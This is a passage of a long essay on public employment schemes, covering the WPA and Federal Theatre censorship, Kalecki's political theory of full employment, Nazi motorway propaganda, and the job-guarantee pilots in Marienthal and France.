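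Private employers hired more people when wages rose, although textbook economics predicts that they would hire fewer. Muralidharan and colleagues explain this by monopsony, a market in which employers are few enough to hold wages down. Suppose a landowner employs ten labourers at 200 rupees a day, and an eleventh would come only for 210. Paying everyone 210 would raise the day's wage bill from 2,000 to 2,310 rupees, so the eleventh labourer would cost 310. If that labourer would add only 250 rupees to the harvest, the landowner does not hire. If a public scheme then offers 210 to anyone, the landowner has to pay the first ten 210 anyway. The eleventh now costs 210, less than the 250 they would add, so the landowner hires them. Consistent with this explanation, employment grew more in villages where a few people owned most of the land, and returns to land fell.

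The number of firms outside farming also grew, and they took on more workers despite the higher wages, probably because labourers had more to spend. The experiment tested better payment in an existing scheme in one well-administered Indian state, so it cannot show what a new job guarantee would do in a city with many employers.

### Kalecki's argument

Employers often oppose public employment schemes, even where a scheme could raise both output and incomes. *Political Aspects of Full Employment* (1943), by the Polish economist Michał Kalecki, offers an explanation. Kalecki argued that governments knew how to end unemployment by spending, and that business leaders would resist this even though it would raise profits. He thought they disliked public investment, subsidies to consumers, and governments being able to create jobs without relying on business confidence. Above all, they feared that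 under lasting full employment the sack would "cease to play its role as a disciplinary measure", because workers who could easily find another job would strike more and obey less. Kalecki thought business leaders valued discipline and political stability more than profits. He expected governments to spend in slumps and then cut back under pressure as jobs returned.

The United States in 1937 fits this prediction. As the economy recovered, the government cut employment in the Works Progress Administration from 2.06 million on 1 May to 1.48 million on 28 August, by the agency's count, and a sharp recession followed. Kalecki cited the episode. But Roosevelt also sincerely wanted to balance the budget, and the country was nowhere near full employment, so fear of undisciplined workers explains the cuts at most in part. The laws of 1939 fit even less well, because they passed when millions were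 out of work.

Southern planters come closer to Kalecki's account, since according to Alston and Ferrie they were defending loyalty as well as low wages. Indian landowners had a simpler motive, because the better-run guarantee cost them money. Kalecki's claim that employers resist full employment even though they gain from it may be true of employers as a class but wrong about the ones who resist most.

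Kalecki also thought that a fascist state could have full employment without business opposition, because the state would discipline workers itself. Nazi Germany had destroyed the unions, and from September 1939, with hardly any unemployment left, workers needed official permission to change jobs. Hungary's public works were similar on a small scale. Their low pay gave private employers little to fear, and mayors could withhold a worker's next contract.

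Western Europe after the war is the main evidence against Kalecki. Several countries kept unemployment at around 2 per cent for two decades, and their businesses mostly accepted it. In a 1971 essay with Tadeusz Kowalik, Kalecki conceded that capitalism had adapted more than expected. But the strikes and price rises of the late 1960s and 1970s, and the governments that then let unemployment rise, suggest that he was wrong about the timing rather than the mechanism.

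### Crowding out, inflation and low-value work

Employers in the 1930s said, with some justification, that relief jobs left them short of workers. Todd Neumann, Price Fishback and Shawn Kantor followed relief spending, private jobs and private earnings month by month in large American cities. After an increase in work relief, private employment fell and private monthly earnings rose. In India, Clément Imbert and John Papp compared districts that received the employment guarantee early with those that received it later, and found the same two effects. They also calculated that poor people, including those who never worked on the scheme, gained a great deal from higher private wages.

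These results conflict with the rise in private jobs in Andhra Pradesh. The randomised study has the stronger design, but it measured an improvement that cost the government nothing extra, whereas a new scheme takes some workers out of the private labour market. A wage floor is also meant to crowd out some private jobs, since a landowner whose business works only at 35 cents a day will lose labourers. Crowding out does more harm inside government, when a town hall replaces its regular staff with cheaper scheme workers. This happens easily, as in Hungarian villages, where public workers do much of the municipal work.

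Supporters of a job guarantee, such as the economist Pavlina Tcherneva, argue that a scheme with a fixed wage steadies prices because it hires people whom private firms have let go and gives them up when firms offer more, so the government never has to bid against other employers. Critics reply that workers just above the wage floor will demand raises too and that firms will pass on the cost, as Kalecki also expected. In Andhra Pradesh wages rose more than prices, but a village can buy goods from elsewhere more easily than a whole country can. The WPA's record doesn't settle the question, because unemployment never fell low enough until the war. The risk of inflation is small if the floor is near what the lowest-paid already earn, but large if it is well above that for millions of people at once, which nobody has tried.

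The WPA built or improved 651,000 miles of road and 125,110 buildings, and laid 24,300 miles of sewers. These are the agency's own totals, and they combine repaired roads with new ones. In its final report, the agency admitted to confusion and waste in the early years, mostly because towns had no plans ready when the money arrived, and recommended keeping a stock of planned projects. Low-value work also has a political cause. Private firms and unions object when a scheme produces anything that firms could sell, so lawmakers confine it to work that nobody would otherwise pay for, as Germany did with its one-euro jobs. Critics can then correctly complain that the work has little value.

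### Why good pay needs protection from dismissal

In 1946 the officials closing down the WPA advised that a future programme should pay customary wages and not require people to go on relief first. Better pay frees workers from planters but, as the leverage model implies, also gives them more to lose if they anger the foreman. If a labourer in the rural South could earn $15 a month in the fields (an invented figure), losing a WPA place would cost $6 a month at the 1936 rate of $21 and $16.20 at the 1939 rate of $31.20. An official who could dismiss workers at will could therefore demand nearly three times as much at the 1939 rate.

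The WPA's protection was weaker than its four levels of appeal suggest. Workers seldom took an individual case far, and officials in Washington could not judge what had happened on a road gang in Georgia. They investigated places with many complaints and corrected the officials there, but often did nothing for the person who had complained. Whenever Congress cut the budget, workers accused foremen of choosing unfairly whom to drop. The relief act of 1939 also required a review of every worker's need every six months, and later acts reduced this to once a year. The first round removed only 2.7 per cent of those reviewed, but those who stayed had to pass further reviews.

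Dismissed workers had little to live on. GG Archives' *The WPA Under the Federal Works Agency*, a reprint of the agency's account of its eligibility rules, notes that unemployment benefit was sometimes as low as $1.50 a week. A government that raises pay can offset the extra leverage this gives it over workers by requiring a stated reason for dismissal, continuing pay until any appeal is over and having someone outside the agency decide the appeal. The WPA offered none of these as a right, and a worker who won an appeal after several months had to pay the rent without WPA wages in the meantime.

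## Censorship, loyalty tests and propaganda

Even when a scheme offers good pay and fair appeals, officials can censor what participants make, bar people for their beliefs or the organisations they join, and claim public credit for the finished work. Americans on work relief faced censorship and loyalty tests from the mid-1930s. The best evidence on claiming credit comes from Germany, where the Nazi regime gained support by building motorways.

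### The WPA arts projects

In 1935 the WPA set up arts projects to pay unemployed actors, musicians, painters and writers for their own kind of work. Together the projects employed up to 40,000 people. *Still Hope For FTP* (1939), a report in the entertainment trade paper *Variety*, put the Federal Theatre Project's peak workforce at 12,700. The project's director, Hallie Flanagan, ran an experimental theatre at Vassar College and had known Harry Hopkins since they were students. Federal Theatre companies performed classics, circuses, puppet shows and "living newspapers", which dramatised current events.

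The first interference came from Roosevelt's own administration. In January 1936 officials objected to *Ethiopia*, a living newspaper with Mussolini and Haile Selassie as characters, because they feared offending foreign governments. Elmer Rice, the project's New York director, resigned over it. In June 1937 the WPA stopped *The Cradle Will Rock*, a musical about a steel town, on the eve of its opening, officially because of budget cuts. The company led the audience to another theatre and performed it there.

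Variety reports that the project later stopped considering plays likely to cause controversy. Historians cannot list the plays that managers never proposed, only the ones that officials stopped.

Officials also objected to the work of writers and painters. In 1937 the governor of Massachusetts objected to passages about Sacco and Vanzetti in the Writers' Project's guide to the state. Massachusetts had executed the two anarchists ten years earlier. In 1940 the WPA's New York administrator had murals at a Brooklyn airfield destroyed because he thought they contained Communist images.

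### The Dies Committee

In July 1938 Martin Dies, a Texas Democrat who chaired a new House committee on "un-American activities", announced an investigation of the theatre and writers' projects, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Letter on Federal Art Project*. J. Parnell Thomas, a New Jersey Republican on the committee, was already attacking the theatre project in the press. Carlson, in a dissertation on Thomas, treats his career as an example of how such a committee can be used politically.

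In an account reprinted by Library of America (2026), Flanagan recalls that Thomas had condemned a play about the young Abraham Lincoln as propaganda to prove that all politicians were crooked. When she met him on a train and asked what he meant, he cited a scene in which Lincoln urges a debating club to discuss useful subjects, such as damming the river, which Thomas called "Communist talk".

Flanagan testified on 6 December 1938. An earlier witness had claimed that only Communist plays could find an audience. In reply, Flanagan listed the project's sponsors, including 271 educational and 95 religious organisations. According to the transcript, *Testimony Before HUAC* (Flanagan, 1938), Joe Starnes of Alabama then read from an article in which Flanagan had credited workers' theatres with "a certain Marlowesque madness". "You are quoting from this Marlowe," he said. "Is he a Communist?" The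 room laughed, but Flanagan was thinking of the 8,000 people who might lose their jobs.

Dies's better question was whether a government theatre should take one side in a controversy. The living newspaper *Power* argued for public ownership of electricity while the administration that paid for it was building public power stations. Flanagan answered that the project did not choose plays by picking sides, which is hard to believe of *Power*. Taxpayers who opposed public power had a fair complaint. Congress could have addressed it by having an independent board choose the plays, or by asking the theatre to stage the opposing case.

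The committee did not investigate fairly. By Flanagan's account, it heard ten witnesses, all from New York, and refused to hear hundreds of others who had asked to testify. Its secretary accepted her written brief for the record, but the committee left it out. Flanagan had an interest in portraying the hearing as unfair, but the transcript supports her description of the questioning.

The committee's January 1939 report had one paragraph on the theatre. It asserted that "a rather large number" of employees were Communists or sympathisers, and that some had felt compelled to join the Workers' Alliance, the union of relief workers, to keep their jobs. The second charge deserved a proper inquiry, because a union that can cost people their jobs restricts them as much as a foreman can. But the committee gave no numbers, and Flanagan had testified that most of her New York staff belonged to theatrical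 unions, which did not let their members join the Alliance.

### How Congress closed the theatre

Congress closed the Federal Theatre Project by ending its funding. In the spring of 1939 a House appropriations subcommittee investigated the WPA. According to Variety, the only theatre worker it invited was a stage manager who said that every show was communistic. Actors' Equity, the actors' union, offered to testify but was not invited.

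Clifton Woodrum, who led the campaign against the theatre, denied any hostility to actors and complained mainly of waste. He had some evidence, since the project had cost around $40 million in four years and box-office takings covered only about 7 per cent of its spending in 1938–39. A revue called *Sing for Your Supper* had been in preparation for 18 months. Flanagan blamed the delay on private producers, who kept hiring away the best performers. Such hiring is a good outcome for a relief programme. The theatre also cost less than 1 per cent of the WPA's budget, and Woodrum attacked its "subversive tendencies" as well as its spending.

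The theatre had few defenders in Congress. It could set up companies only where at least 25 suitable professionals were on relief, so New York received more than half of its money and California about a sixth. Most members of Congress therefore had few constituents who would be hurt by its closure. Vassar's *June 30, 1939* (1939) adds that union leaders and the administration's own budget officials had turned against the project, largely because of its success in New York, Chicago and Los Angeles.

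Congress closed the WPA's theatre programme through the agency's annual funding. The *Emergency Relief Appropriation Act of 1939* (U.S. Congress, 1939) gave the WPA $1.477 billion for one year and banned spending any of it on theatre. The old funds ran out at midnight on 30 June, and the bill reached Roosevelt at ten that night, according to *Another Defeat* (Wairarapa Times-Age, 1939), a cable printed in the New Zealand press. Roosevelt could not veto the theatre ban alone, and he said he could not "stop relief for the needy", so he signed the bill while condemning the closure as "discrimination of the worst type".

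Theatre workers stayed on the payroll until the end of September, without working, while officials looked for other jobs for them. The remaining arts projects had to raise a quarter of their money locally, which Variety expected to be almost impossible in small towns. The Writers' Project survived with a much smaller budget, and the states took over administering its funds.

Congress closed the theatre after its members had spent a year attacking the content of plays, and it spared other arts projects that also cost money. It was entitled to decide that the country could not afford a national theatre, and its members had to answer to voters for that decision. But they never had to prove that a play was Communist propaganda or defend the closure in court. If the theatre's budget had been fixed for several years, they would have had to argue for closing it separately, without the wages of two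 million other relief workers at stake.

### Affidavits for relief workers

Congress also used the relief acts to exclude people from WPA jobs. The first restrictions applied to foreigners, according to the WPA's summary, reprinted by GG Archives. In 1936 Congress barred the agency from knowingly employing anyone who was in the country illegally. The following year it barred foreigners who had not applied for citizenship. In February 1939 it excluded all non-citizens and required every WPA worker to swear that they were a citizen.

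After restricting WPA jobs by nationality, Congress began restricting them by political opinion. The relief act of June 1939 excluded anyone who advocated overthrowing the government by force or violence, or who belonged to an organisation that did. A year later, just after France had fallen to Germany, Congress barred all Communists and members of the German American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation. Workers had to sign an affidavit to receive WPA wages.

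According to *Lambrou v. Miner*, the affidavit required workers to swear that they were not Communists or Bund members and would not become either while the WPA paid them. Lambrou refused to sign in June 1940, believing that the demand violated the Constitution, lost the job and sued.

Joseph Schneider, a WPA worker in Wisconsin, swore that he was not a Communist, and prosecutors later accused him of lying. One indictment, under the relief act, charged him with swearing falsely and with taking $41.40 in wages to which Communists had no right. In *United States v. Schneider* (1942), the federal judge, Duffy, threw out that indictment. He saw "no necessary or logical connection" between a person's beliefs and their distress, which the act was meant to relieve. The act's wording also went further than the 1939 ban. Congress had dropped the phrase about force and violence, so the act could exclude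 people who wanted to change the form of government by lawful means. It also barred any "Communist", whether or not they belonged to the Communist Party.

Duffy let a second indictment go ahead, under the general law against false statements to the government. The judge reasoned that Schneider could have declined to answer the question if he thought it unconstitutional. But a worker who declined lost the job, as Lambrou had, even if he was not a Communist and only objected to the question. A Communist had to give up the job or risk prison by signing.

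Supporters of the ban could argue that a government should not pay people who want to destroy it, and that the Communist Party took direction from Moscow. That is a good reason to vet people with access to weapons or secrets, but a poor reason to refuse a labourer a place on a road gang. Congress had only recently made it a crime, in the Hatch Act, to deny people relief because of their politics. Congress also put the ban on advocating violent overthrow, and its affidavit, into other spending laws, including the one that funded the National Park Service.

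Unlike young men in German labour camps, American relief workers did not have to attend political lessons. But a test of belief can silence people without such lessons, and the affidavit gave workers a reason to avoid any meeting or newspaper that might look Communist to an investigator. The numbers of refusals and prosecutions would not show how many workers did so.

### German motorways and the vote of August 1934

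A government can gain politically from public works without pressuring the workers. In *Highway to Hitler*, Voigtländer and Voth (2026) measured how much support the Nazi regime gained from building motorways. They compared votes in 3,231 towns and cities in November 1933, when the Nazi Party was the only party on the ballot, and in August 1934, when a referendum asked voters to make Hitler both chancellor and president. Large-scale motorway construction began between the two votes, but none of the new roads had opened to traffic by the second vote.

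The regime won about 90 per cent of the vote both times, but towns within 20 kilometres of the building work moved in its favour by about 0.8 of a percentage point compared with the rest. Another estimate puts the shift towards the regime at 1.1 to 2.8 points more beside a motorway site than 100 kilometres away, depending on which other differences between towns the researchers allowed for. Since so few people openly opposed the regime, these small changes imply that roughly 9 to 17 per cent of its opponents at the sites changed sides.

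Planners might have chosen routes through places that were already warming to Hitler, so Voigtländer and Voth looked at the 1,978 towns within 20 kilometres of any route on the official plan. By the summer of 1934 work had started near 1,068 of them. The other 910 were smaller, less industrial and more Catholic, so the researchers weighted them to resemble the first group. Support for Hitler still rose about 0.6 of a point more in the towns near construction, with a margin of error from about 0.1 to 1.1.

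That comparison probably understates the effect. Some of the 910 towns were near routes that the government had approved and announced but not begun building, and these announcements won about as much support as construction did.

Two other checks support this result. Distance from the future building sites did not predict the Nazi vote in earlier elections. Voigtländer and Voth also used the slope of the land to work out the cheapest routes between the cities at either end of the highways, because terrain does not depend on local politics. Towns near these routes also swung towards the regime, and estimates based on the routes were larger than the original ones.

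Local jobs do not explain the swing. In 253 larger towns with suitable records, unemployment fell from 23 to 11 per cent between June 1933 and February 1935, and it fell no faster near the motorways. Only 59,000 people worked on the motorways in August 1934, although national unemployment had fallen by about 3.5 million since Hitler took office. Crews often moved with the route instead of being hired locally. Support for the regime rose most where unemployment fell most, so the recovery did help Hitler, but it helped him both near the motorways and far from them.

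Radio made a large difference. The government owned the stations and broadcast the start of construction live, with speeches by Hitler and Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister. The effect of being near a motorway was about four times as large where the signal was strong as where it was weak, and there it was too small to distinguish from zero. Voigtländer and Voth conclude that people took the roads as proof of the regime's claim to have ended the slump. The effect was strongest in states where governments had been unstable before 1933, and weak where many people had voted Communist.

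The vote was not free, since storm troopers stood guard at polling stations in 1933 and the regime had banned every other party. Voigtländer and Voth found no sign that fraud was more common near the motorways. They acknowledge that the roads may have persuaded some people that the regime was too strong to oppose, rather than winning their approval.

The motorway workers were often unconvinced by the propaganda. Many were unskilled men from the big cities who lived in barracks under harsh discipline for low pay. Some painted anti-Nazi slogans on lorries, and some went on strike. The regime still gained votes from people who only watched the road being built or heard about it on the radio, and it gained votes along approved routes before any workers arrived. Better pay, a right to leave and fair appeals would have made the workers freer, but would not have stopped these gains.

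### When a government may take credit

Supporters of public works can reply that a government deserves votes for building something useful, and that elections are partly a way for voters to reward results. Voigtländer and Voth cite research showing that transfers and public spending can win votes in democracies, although the overall pattern is often unclear. Germany was building motorways before the Nazis took power. Konrad Adenauer, then mayor of Cologne, organised the building of one between Cologne and Bonn to reduce unemployment, and it opened in 1932.

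In a democracy, opponents can dispute the government's claims and voters can reject them without fear. Roosevelt took credit for the WPA, but hostile newspapers ridiculed its projects as "boondoggling", Republicans campaigned against it, and the Democrats lost many seats in the 1938 midterm elections. In Nazi Germany, no opposition newspaper could report that the motorways employed few people, and voters had no other party to choose.

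Elected governments can still claim credit unfairly, as Orbán's government did by citing an unemployment rate that left out public workers. Even *Power* was partly an advertisement for Roosevelt's electricity policy. Rules can limit this by keeping politicians' names off building sites, restricting publicity before elections and requiring an independent office to publish the employment figures.

Such rules work only if people hear the independent figures. Voigtländer and Voth could not measure how much a free press would have weakened the motorways' effect on votes, because no part of Germany had a free press in 1934. But the motorways won the regime hardly any votes in places with poor radio reception, so it needed broadcasts as well as construction. A rival station could have reported that unemployment was falling just as fast in towns with no motorway.

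## Voluntary job-guarantee pilots in Austria and France

In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, a settlement near Vienna where hardly anyone had a job after the textile factory closed at the start of the Depression. Ninety years later, Austria's public employment service offered a job to every long-term unemployed person in the same town, and France was trying something similar in dozens of districts. People could turn these jobs down, and the designers said they wanted the work to suit the worker.

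### The unemployed of Marienthal

*Die Arbeitslosen von Marienthal* (1933) describes 478 families, about three quarters of which had no one in work. The team collected household budgets and diaries of how people spent the day, and timed them as they walked down the main street. People had more free time than ever but did less with it, both at home and in politics. The men walked more slowly than the women and stopped more often. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half, although it had stopped charging for them. Subscriptions to the socialist daily fell even further, despite a cheap rate for the unemployed.

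Jahoda and her colleagues sorted the families into four types: unbroken, resigned, desperate and apathetic. Most were resigned. Average income fell from each type to the next, so the study could not separate the effect of having no work from the effect of having no money. The authorities stopped the benefit of anyone caught earning, including a man who played the harmonica for small change, so people had little freedom to improve their position.

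Kasy and Lehner (2025) point out in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* that Jahoda's team had no comparison group. Jahoda, who went into exile in Britain, later developed the team's findings into a theory that, besides a wage, a job gives people structured time, contact with others, a shared purpose, recognition and activity.

### The guarantee of 2020

The pilot, known as MAGMA, ran from October 2020 to March 2024 in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. Residents qualified if they had been out of work for a year, or for nine months, which put them at risk of reaching a year. In total, 112 people qualified.

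Participants began with a compulsory preparation course of about eight weeks, which included counselling, training and help with health problems. Anyone who skipped it could lose unemployment benefit under the ordinary rules. After the course, participants were free to refuse the job. According to *Marienthal.reversed*, a University of Vienna study by Quinz, Spengler and Flecker (2023), those who did so stayed registered as unemployed and faced no financial penalty.

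Staff first looked for a job for each participant with an ordinary employer. If the job was subsidised, the employment service paid the whole labour cost for three months and two thirds of it for the next nine. Everyone else was offered a job at a social enterprise run by it.works, a private contractor. Its workers restored furniture, looked after public gardens, sewed, and helped to build a cycle path. One man, who had made more than 600 job applications in three years, catalogued the history of the settlement for the local museum. Participants could propose projects, change tasks, and work part-time if their health or family required it. They earned at least the minimum in the relevant collective agreement, about €1,500 a month in 2020, when the average wage in the town was €3,308. Of the 112 people who qualified, 45 worked at the social enterprise, 22 found subsidised jobs with other employers,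 and 13 found unsubsidised ones.

Kasy and Lehner report that nobody who finished the course and received an offer turned it down. This suggests the jobs were attractive, but it also means the promise that refusal would carry no penalty was never tested.

### How the evaluation worked

Kasy and Lehner helped design the pilot so that they could measure its effects. They paired the first 62 participants by age, sex, health, education, migration background, previous benefit and time out of work. A random draw decided which member of each pair started in October 2020 and which in February 2021. A survey in February 2021 compared the first wave, who had been due to start work in December, with the second, who were just beginning the course.

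To estimate the pilot's effect on Gramatneusiedl, the researchers built a comparison town from the 25 most similar municipalities in Lower Austria, weighted so that the mixture matched Gramatneusiedl's unemployment over the previous ten years. Ebreichsdorf, a nearby town, made up almost half of the mixture. The researchers published the weights before the pilot began, so they could not later pick a comparison that made the pilot look better. They also surveyed 71 long-term unemployed people in three of these towns, because the second wave of participants soon entered the program and could not serve as a comparison for long.

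The table gives the main results of the randomised comparison. Apart from employment and income, every measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Outcome, February 2021 | First wave | Second wave | Chance of so large a gap if the pilot had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of days in work since October | 53% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| Monthly income | €1,280 | €888 | under 0.1% |
| Economic security | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.4% |
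| Benefits of work, whole index | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.1% |
| Recognition by others | 0.75 | 0.62 | 3% |
| Activity | 0.67 | 0.56 | 6% |
| Social interaction | 0.65 | 0.57 | 12% |
| Shared purpose | 0.62 | 0.55 | 16% |
| Structure to the day | 0.72 | 0.67 | 17% |
| Physical health | 0.83 | 0.76 | 12% |
| Freedom from depression | 0.69 | 0.64 | 31% |

The gains in work and income are clear, but the evidence on Jahoda's ideas is weaker than Kasy and Lehner's conclusion implies. They describe large effects on purpose, social contact and the structure of the day, but none of the three is statistically significant on its own. The index as a whole rose clearly, though almost a third of the rise came from reduced money worries, which it also measures. Members of the first wave had met about nine new people in the past month, compared with about four in the second wave, but the first wave had no more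 people to discuss work with. Only 43 people answered most questions, so the survey could easily have missed moderate effects, including on health.

A year later, with both waves in work, the index was still well above its level in the other towns. The income gap had shrunk from nearly €400 a month to about €136. Only about a third of the people Kasy and Lehner approached in the other towns responded, versus three quarters in Gramatneusiedl, so these later comparisons are less reliable.

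Quinz and colleagues followed 25 participants for two years and asked more about daily life. The share who felt that others valued them rose from 40 to 84 per cent, and the share who could save something at the end of the month rose from 28 to 64 per cent. Interviews also suggested better family relationships and new friendships. The study had no comparison group, and the interviews took place in it.works' own rooms during working hours, where participants may have been reluctant to criticise their employer. Even so, just over a quarter of participants were unfulfilled. They tended to have higher qualifications or long experience in a trade, and the pilot had no job that used those skills.

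### Effects on the town and the budget

Long-term unemployment fell by about 1.5 percentage points, to under 1 per cent of working-age residents, a bigger drop than in any of the 25 comparison municipalities. Total unemployment fell by about one percentage point, but roughly three in ten comparison towns did as well or better, so this drop could be due to chance. If every guaranteed job had pushed someone else out of work, short-term unemployment would have risen from about 3 to 4.5 per cent. It did not rise by anything close to that, though the data could not rule out a smaller effect.

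People who were not yet eligible found jobs faster than similar people in the comparison towns, which suggests that they did not stop looking for work while waiting for a guaranteed job. Over three and a half years, participants were employed for an average of 771 days, compared with 216 for people in those towns. Only 29 of the extra days were in unsubsidised jobs.

The employment service and social insurance together spent €1,092 a month on each participant and €850 on each comparison person. The pilot added €731 a month in programme spending per participant, but lower benefit payments offset €489 of that, about two thirds. Taxes and contributions offset some of the rest.

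### After March 2024

The guaranteed jobs ended with the pilot, on schedule. Quinz and colleagues had warned a year earlier that the time limit was already making some participants less hopeful, especially older people and those in poor health. They recommended a guarantee with no end date for people with almost no chance of another job. Kasy and Lehner's figures stop when the pilot did, so they do not show how many of its last workers became unemployed again.

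Politicians were quicker to follow up. Sven Hergovich, who started the pilot as head of the employment service in Lower Austria, now leads the province's Social Democrats. Vienna.at's *Long-term Unemployment* describes a visit to the town by Hergovich and the finance minister, Markus Marterbauer, who called such projects very useful in the long run. However, the government's plan for 2026 and 2027 was a programme of non-profit jobs for people over 55, not a guarantee. Kontrast.at, a site close to the Social Democrats, accused the rival People's Party in Lower Austria of thinking itself too good for the idea. The employment service, AMS Niederösterreich, says in its leaflet *AMS NÖ Modellprojekt Arbeitsplatzgarantie Marienthal (MAGMA)* that it has "abolished" long-term unemployment in the town. The European Commission provided €23 million for pilots elsewhere.

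### The French territories

France's version has lasted longer and employs far more people. The anti-poverty movement ATD Quart Monde and other associations proposed "zero long-term unemployment territories". Parliament authorised ten in 2016, and a second law allowed many more in 2020. *Territoire zéro chômeur de longue durée* (Jany-Catrice and Vatan, 2026), a review of the research for the national research centre CNRS, counts 85 territories and more than 4,300 employees.

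A municipality or group of municipalities applies to take part and sets up a local employment committee of the public bodies and associations involved. The committee looks for long-term unemployed residents, checks that they qualify and confirms that they want to join. A special employer, an *entreprise à but d'emploi* (company whose purpose is employment), must then hire them without picking the most capable. Each gets a permanent contract at the minimum wage and chooses how many hours to work. The companies run repair workshops, reuse centres, food shops and market gardens, and must not compete with local firms or public services.

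The permanent contract is the strongest protection in either country. A Hungarian mayor could let a five-month contract lapse without giving a reason, but a French employer must have grounds for dismissal and may have to defend them before a labour court. Dismissed workers can usually claim unemployment insurance, so they don't immediately have to rely on minimum income.

The state and the *départements*, the county-level authorities that pay France's minimum income benefit, cover most of the wage. According to the Sénat committee summary *Expérimentation « Territoires zéro chômeur de longue durée »* (2026), the subsidy is 95 per cent of the minimum wage for each full-time job, and the *départements* provide 15 per cent of it. The company has to earn the rest of the wage.

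### Does the money saved on unemployment pay for the jobs?

The founders argued that long-term unemployment already costs the public about as much as a job would. The state pays benefits, loses tax revenue and bears the costs of ill health and debt, and they reasoned that it could spend that money on wages instead.

Official evaluators accept that the jobs avoid some public spending but find that the savings cover much less of the cost. The scientific committee that assessed the second phase put the gross cost of a full-time job at €26,600 a year, excluding management costs and indirect subsidies. Only about 37 per cent of those hired had been receiving minimum income, which was worth roughly €7,000 a year to a single person, so the average saving is perhaps €2,600 per job. Taxes, contributions and savings on other benefits also offset the cost, but they would have to be very large to cover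 the rest. In Austria avoided benefits covered more of the cost because most participants would otherwise have drawn unemployment benefit.

Supporters reply that this accounting leaves out better health, better prospects for children and the value of the work itself. These gains may be real, but they are hard to measure. Jany-Catrice and Vatan explain that employees of the special companies, who are more often women, older or disabled, differ so much from other jobseekers that statistical comparisons give few solid results. Their brief relies more on interviews, which found gains in self-esteem, health and social ties, but also disappointment and sometimes distress at work.

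The scientific committee and the state auditors, the Cour des comptes, both found that the scheme reached people whom other programmes had missed, and both recommended targeting it more narrowly to limit costs. The campaign association welcomed the committee's report as support for making the scheme permanent (TZCLD, 2025, press release). Jany-Catrice and Vatan fear that tighter targeting would turn a job guarantee into a last resort.

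### Where the French scheme fell short of its promise

The founders of the French scheme wanted a job for every volunteer. Most companies could not take more than about a hundred people, and some territories had several hundred volunteers, so committees began sending the others to training courses, other subsidised employers or ordinary firms. Unlike India's villagers, French volunteers had no legal claim when they did not get work.

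Employees also lost some of their choice of work. The national fund that supervises the companies pressed them to earn between €5,000 and €8,000 a year per full-time job, but 63 per cent earned less than €5,000. To raise their income, some closed activities that employees had helped to choose and moved people to work they had not chosen. In some places, subcontracting for large firms replaced urban market gardening. Companies that resisted came into conflict with the fund, and some went into liquidation.

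Few employees leave, although the pay is low and unlikely to rise. Jany-Catrice and Vatan say this is because employees believe they would never find such conditions elsewhere. That belief reflects well on the scheme, but people with poor alternatives may put up with a lot to stay. Only 30 per cent of those who left worked even one day in the following six months, some of them at another of the special companies. Staff shortages make the problem worse. Supervisors often lack training for employees' difficulties, and many leave.

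### The law of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the National Assembly voted by 258 to 3 to make the scheme permanent, according to Mediatico's *Victoire pour Territoires zéro chômeur* (2026). The law of 30 November takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the experiment would have expired. Le Média Social's *Territoires zéro chômeur* (2026) reports that local authorities can choose whether to set up a territory, and that decrees must still settle many details. People will qualify after a year without work despite looking for it.

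The law gives the scheme a permanent place in the labour code, but gives unemployed people no right to a job. The Senate committee removed the *départements*' compulsory contribution and allowed those already paying to withdraw with a year's notice. Grandguillaume, the association's president, notes in *La loi TZCLD enfin adoptée !* (2026) that the Assembly then adopted the Senate's text unchanged. Funding is uncertain, and Denis Prost, the association's vice-president, warns in ASH's *TZCLD crée des dynamiques vertueuses qui ne se limitent pas au retour* (2026) that 1,200 jobs could disappear without secure finance. Although permanent contracts protect workers from a manager's whims, they do not protect them if the company closes.

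### Which freedoms the evaluations measured

The two schemes promised participants more freedom than any other in this history of public employment. Researchers checked only some of those promises.

| Promise | Austria | France |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the job without penalty | In the rules; no one with an offer refused | Volunteers only; no test of what refusal costs |
| Get a job on qualifying | Measured: long-term unemployment nearly disappeared | Measured: many volunteers did not get one |
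| Choose the work | Measured: most were satisfied, just over a quarter unfulfilled | Measured: some companies moved staff to unchosen work |
| Choose the hours | Participants confirmed that work fitted around care duties | Researchers found it decisive for single mothers and disabled people |
| Keep the job | Time-limited | Permanent contract; some companies closed |
| Complain, organise or vote freely | Not measured | Not reported |

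Kasy and Lehner's questionnaire covers income, health, friendships and attitudes, but has no question about whether participants could complain safely. The closest it has is a set of ten questions about risk, including one about disagreeing with an authority figure and one about voicing an unpopular view at work. The first and second waves scored about the same on the whole set, but this is little evidence of how either felt towards it.works.

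The Austrian pilot also had some power over its workers. In the leverage model, losing a place in early 2021 would have cost a participant about €390 a month, minus the value they put on being spared the effort of the work. Managers dismissed a few people for very long sick leave or for breaking rules. Quinz and colleagues conclude that ordinary benefits must continue alongside any guarantee, partly so that taking part remains voluntary. Some participants, though, wanted managers to put more pressure on colleagues who did little, because they worried about the project's reputation.

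### What a pilot cannot show

Both schemes began with people who wanted them to succeed. The employment service in Lower Austria invented the pilot, paid for it and helped design the evaluation. In France, local groups usually spent three or four years preparing, without knowing whether they would be accepted, and places without money or committed officials dropped out. The results therefore come from places where a guarantee was most likely to work. A national scheme would also have to run in towns where the council is indifferent or hostile.

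The Austrian project had social workers and psychologists on site, and participants could see them as often as they liked. Its budget was €7.4 million for an expected 150 people, or nearly €50,000 each over three and a half years. France already struggles to find and keep enough supervisors for about 4,300 employees. At €26,600 a job, a million places would cost €26.6 billion a year before savings, and the country would need to train tens of thousands of supervisors. The projects are also too small to show how a guarantee would affect wages and prices, because hardly any private employer had to compete with them.

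The pilots also gave political parties very little to capture. The guarantee in Gramatneusiedl involved about 60 people at first, in a labour force of around 4,000, and the French territories average about 50 employees each. The Social Democrats could claim credit for the Austrian pilot, but a mayor who threatened all its workers would have gained only a handful of votes and risked being found out by two teams of university researchers. French committees have some discretion because they decide who qualifies for scarce places. Jany-Catrice and Vatan report no political favouritism, but their review covers how the scheme worked and does not examine whom the committees favoured. A better test would be to run a guarantee through at least one local election in poor villages with a dominant mayor, and to ask workers about pressure using the list method that Mares and Young used in Hungary.

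## How displacement by AI differs from the Depression

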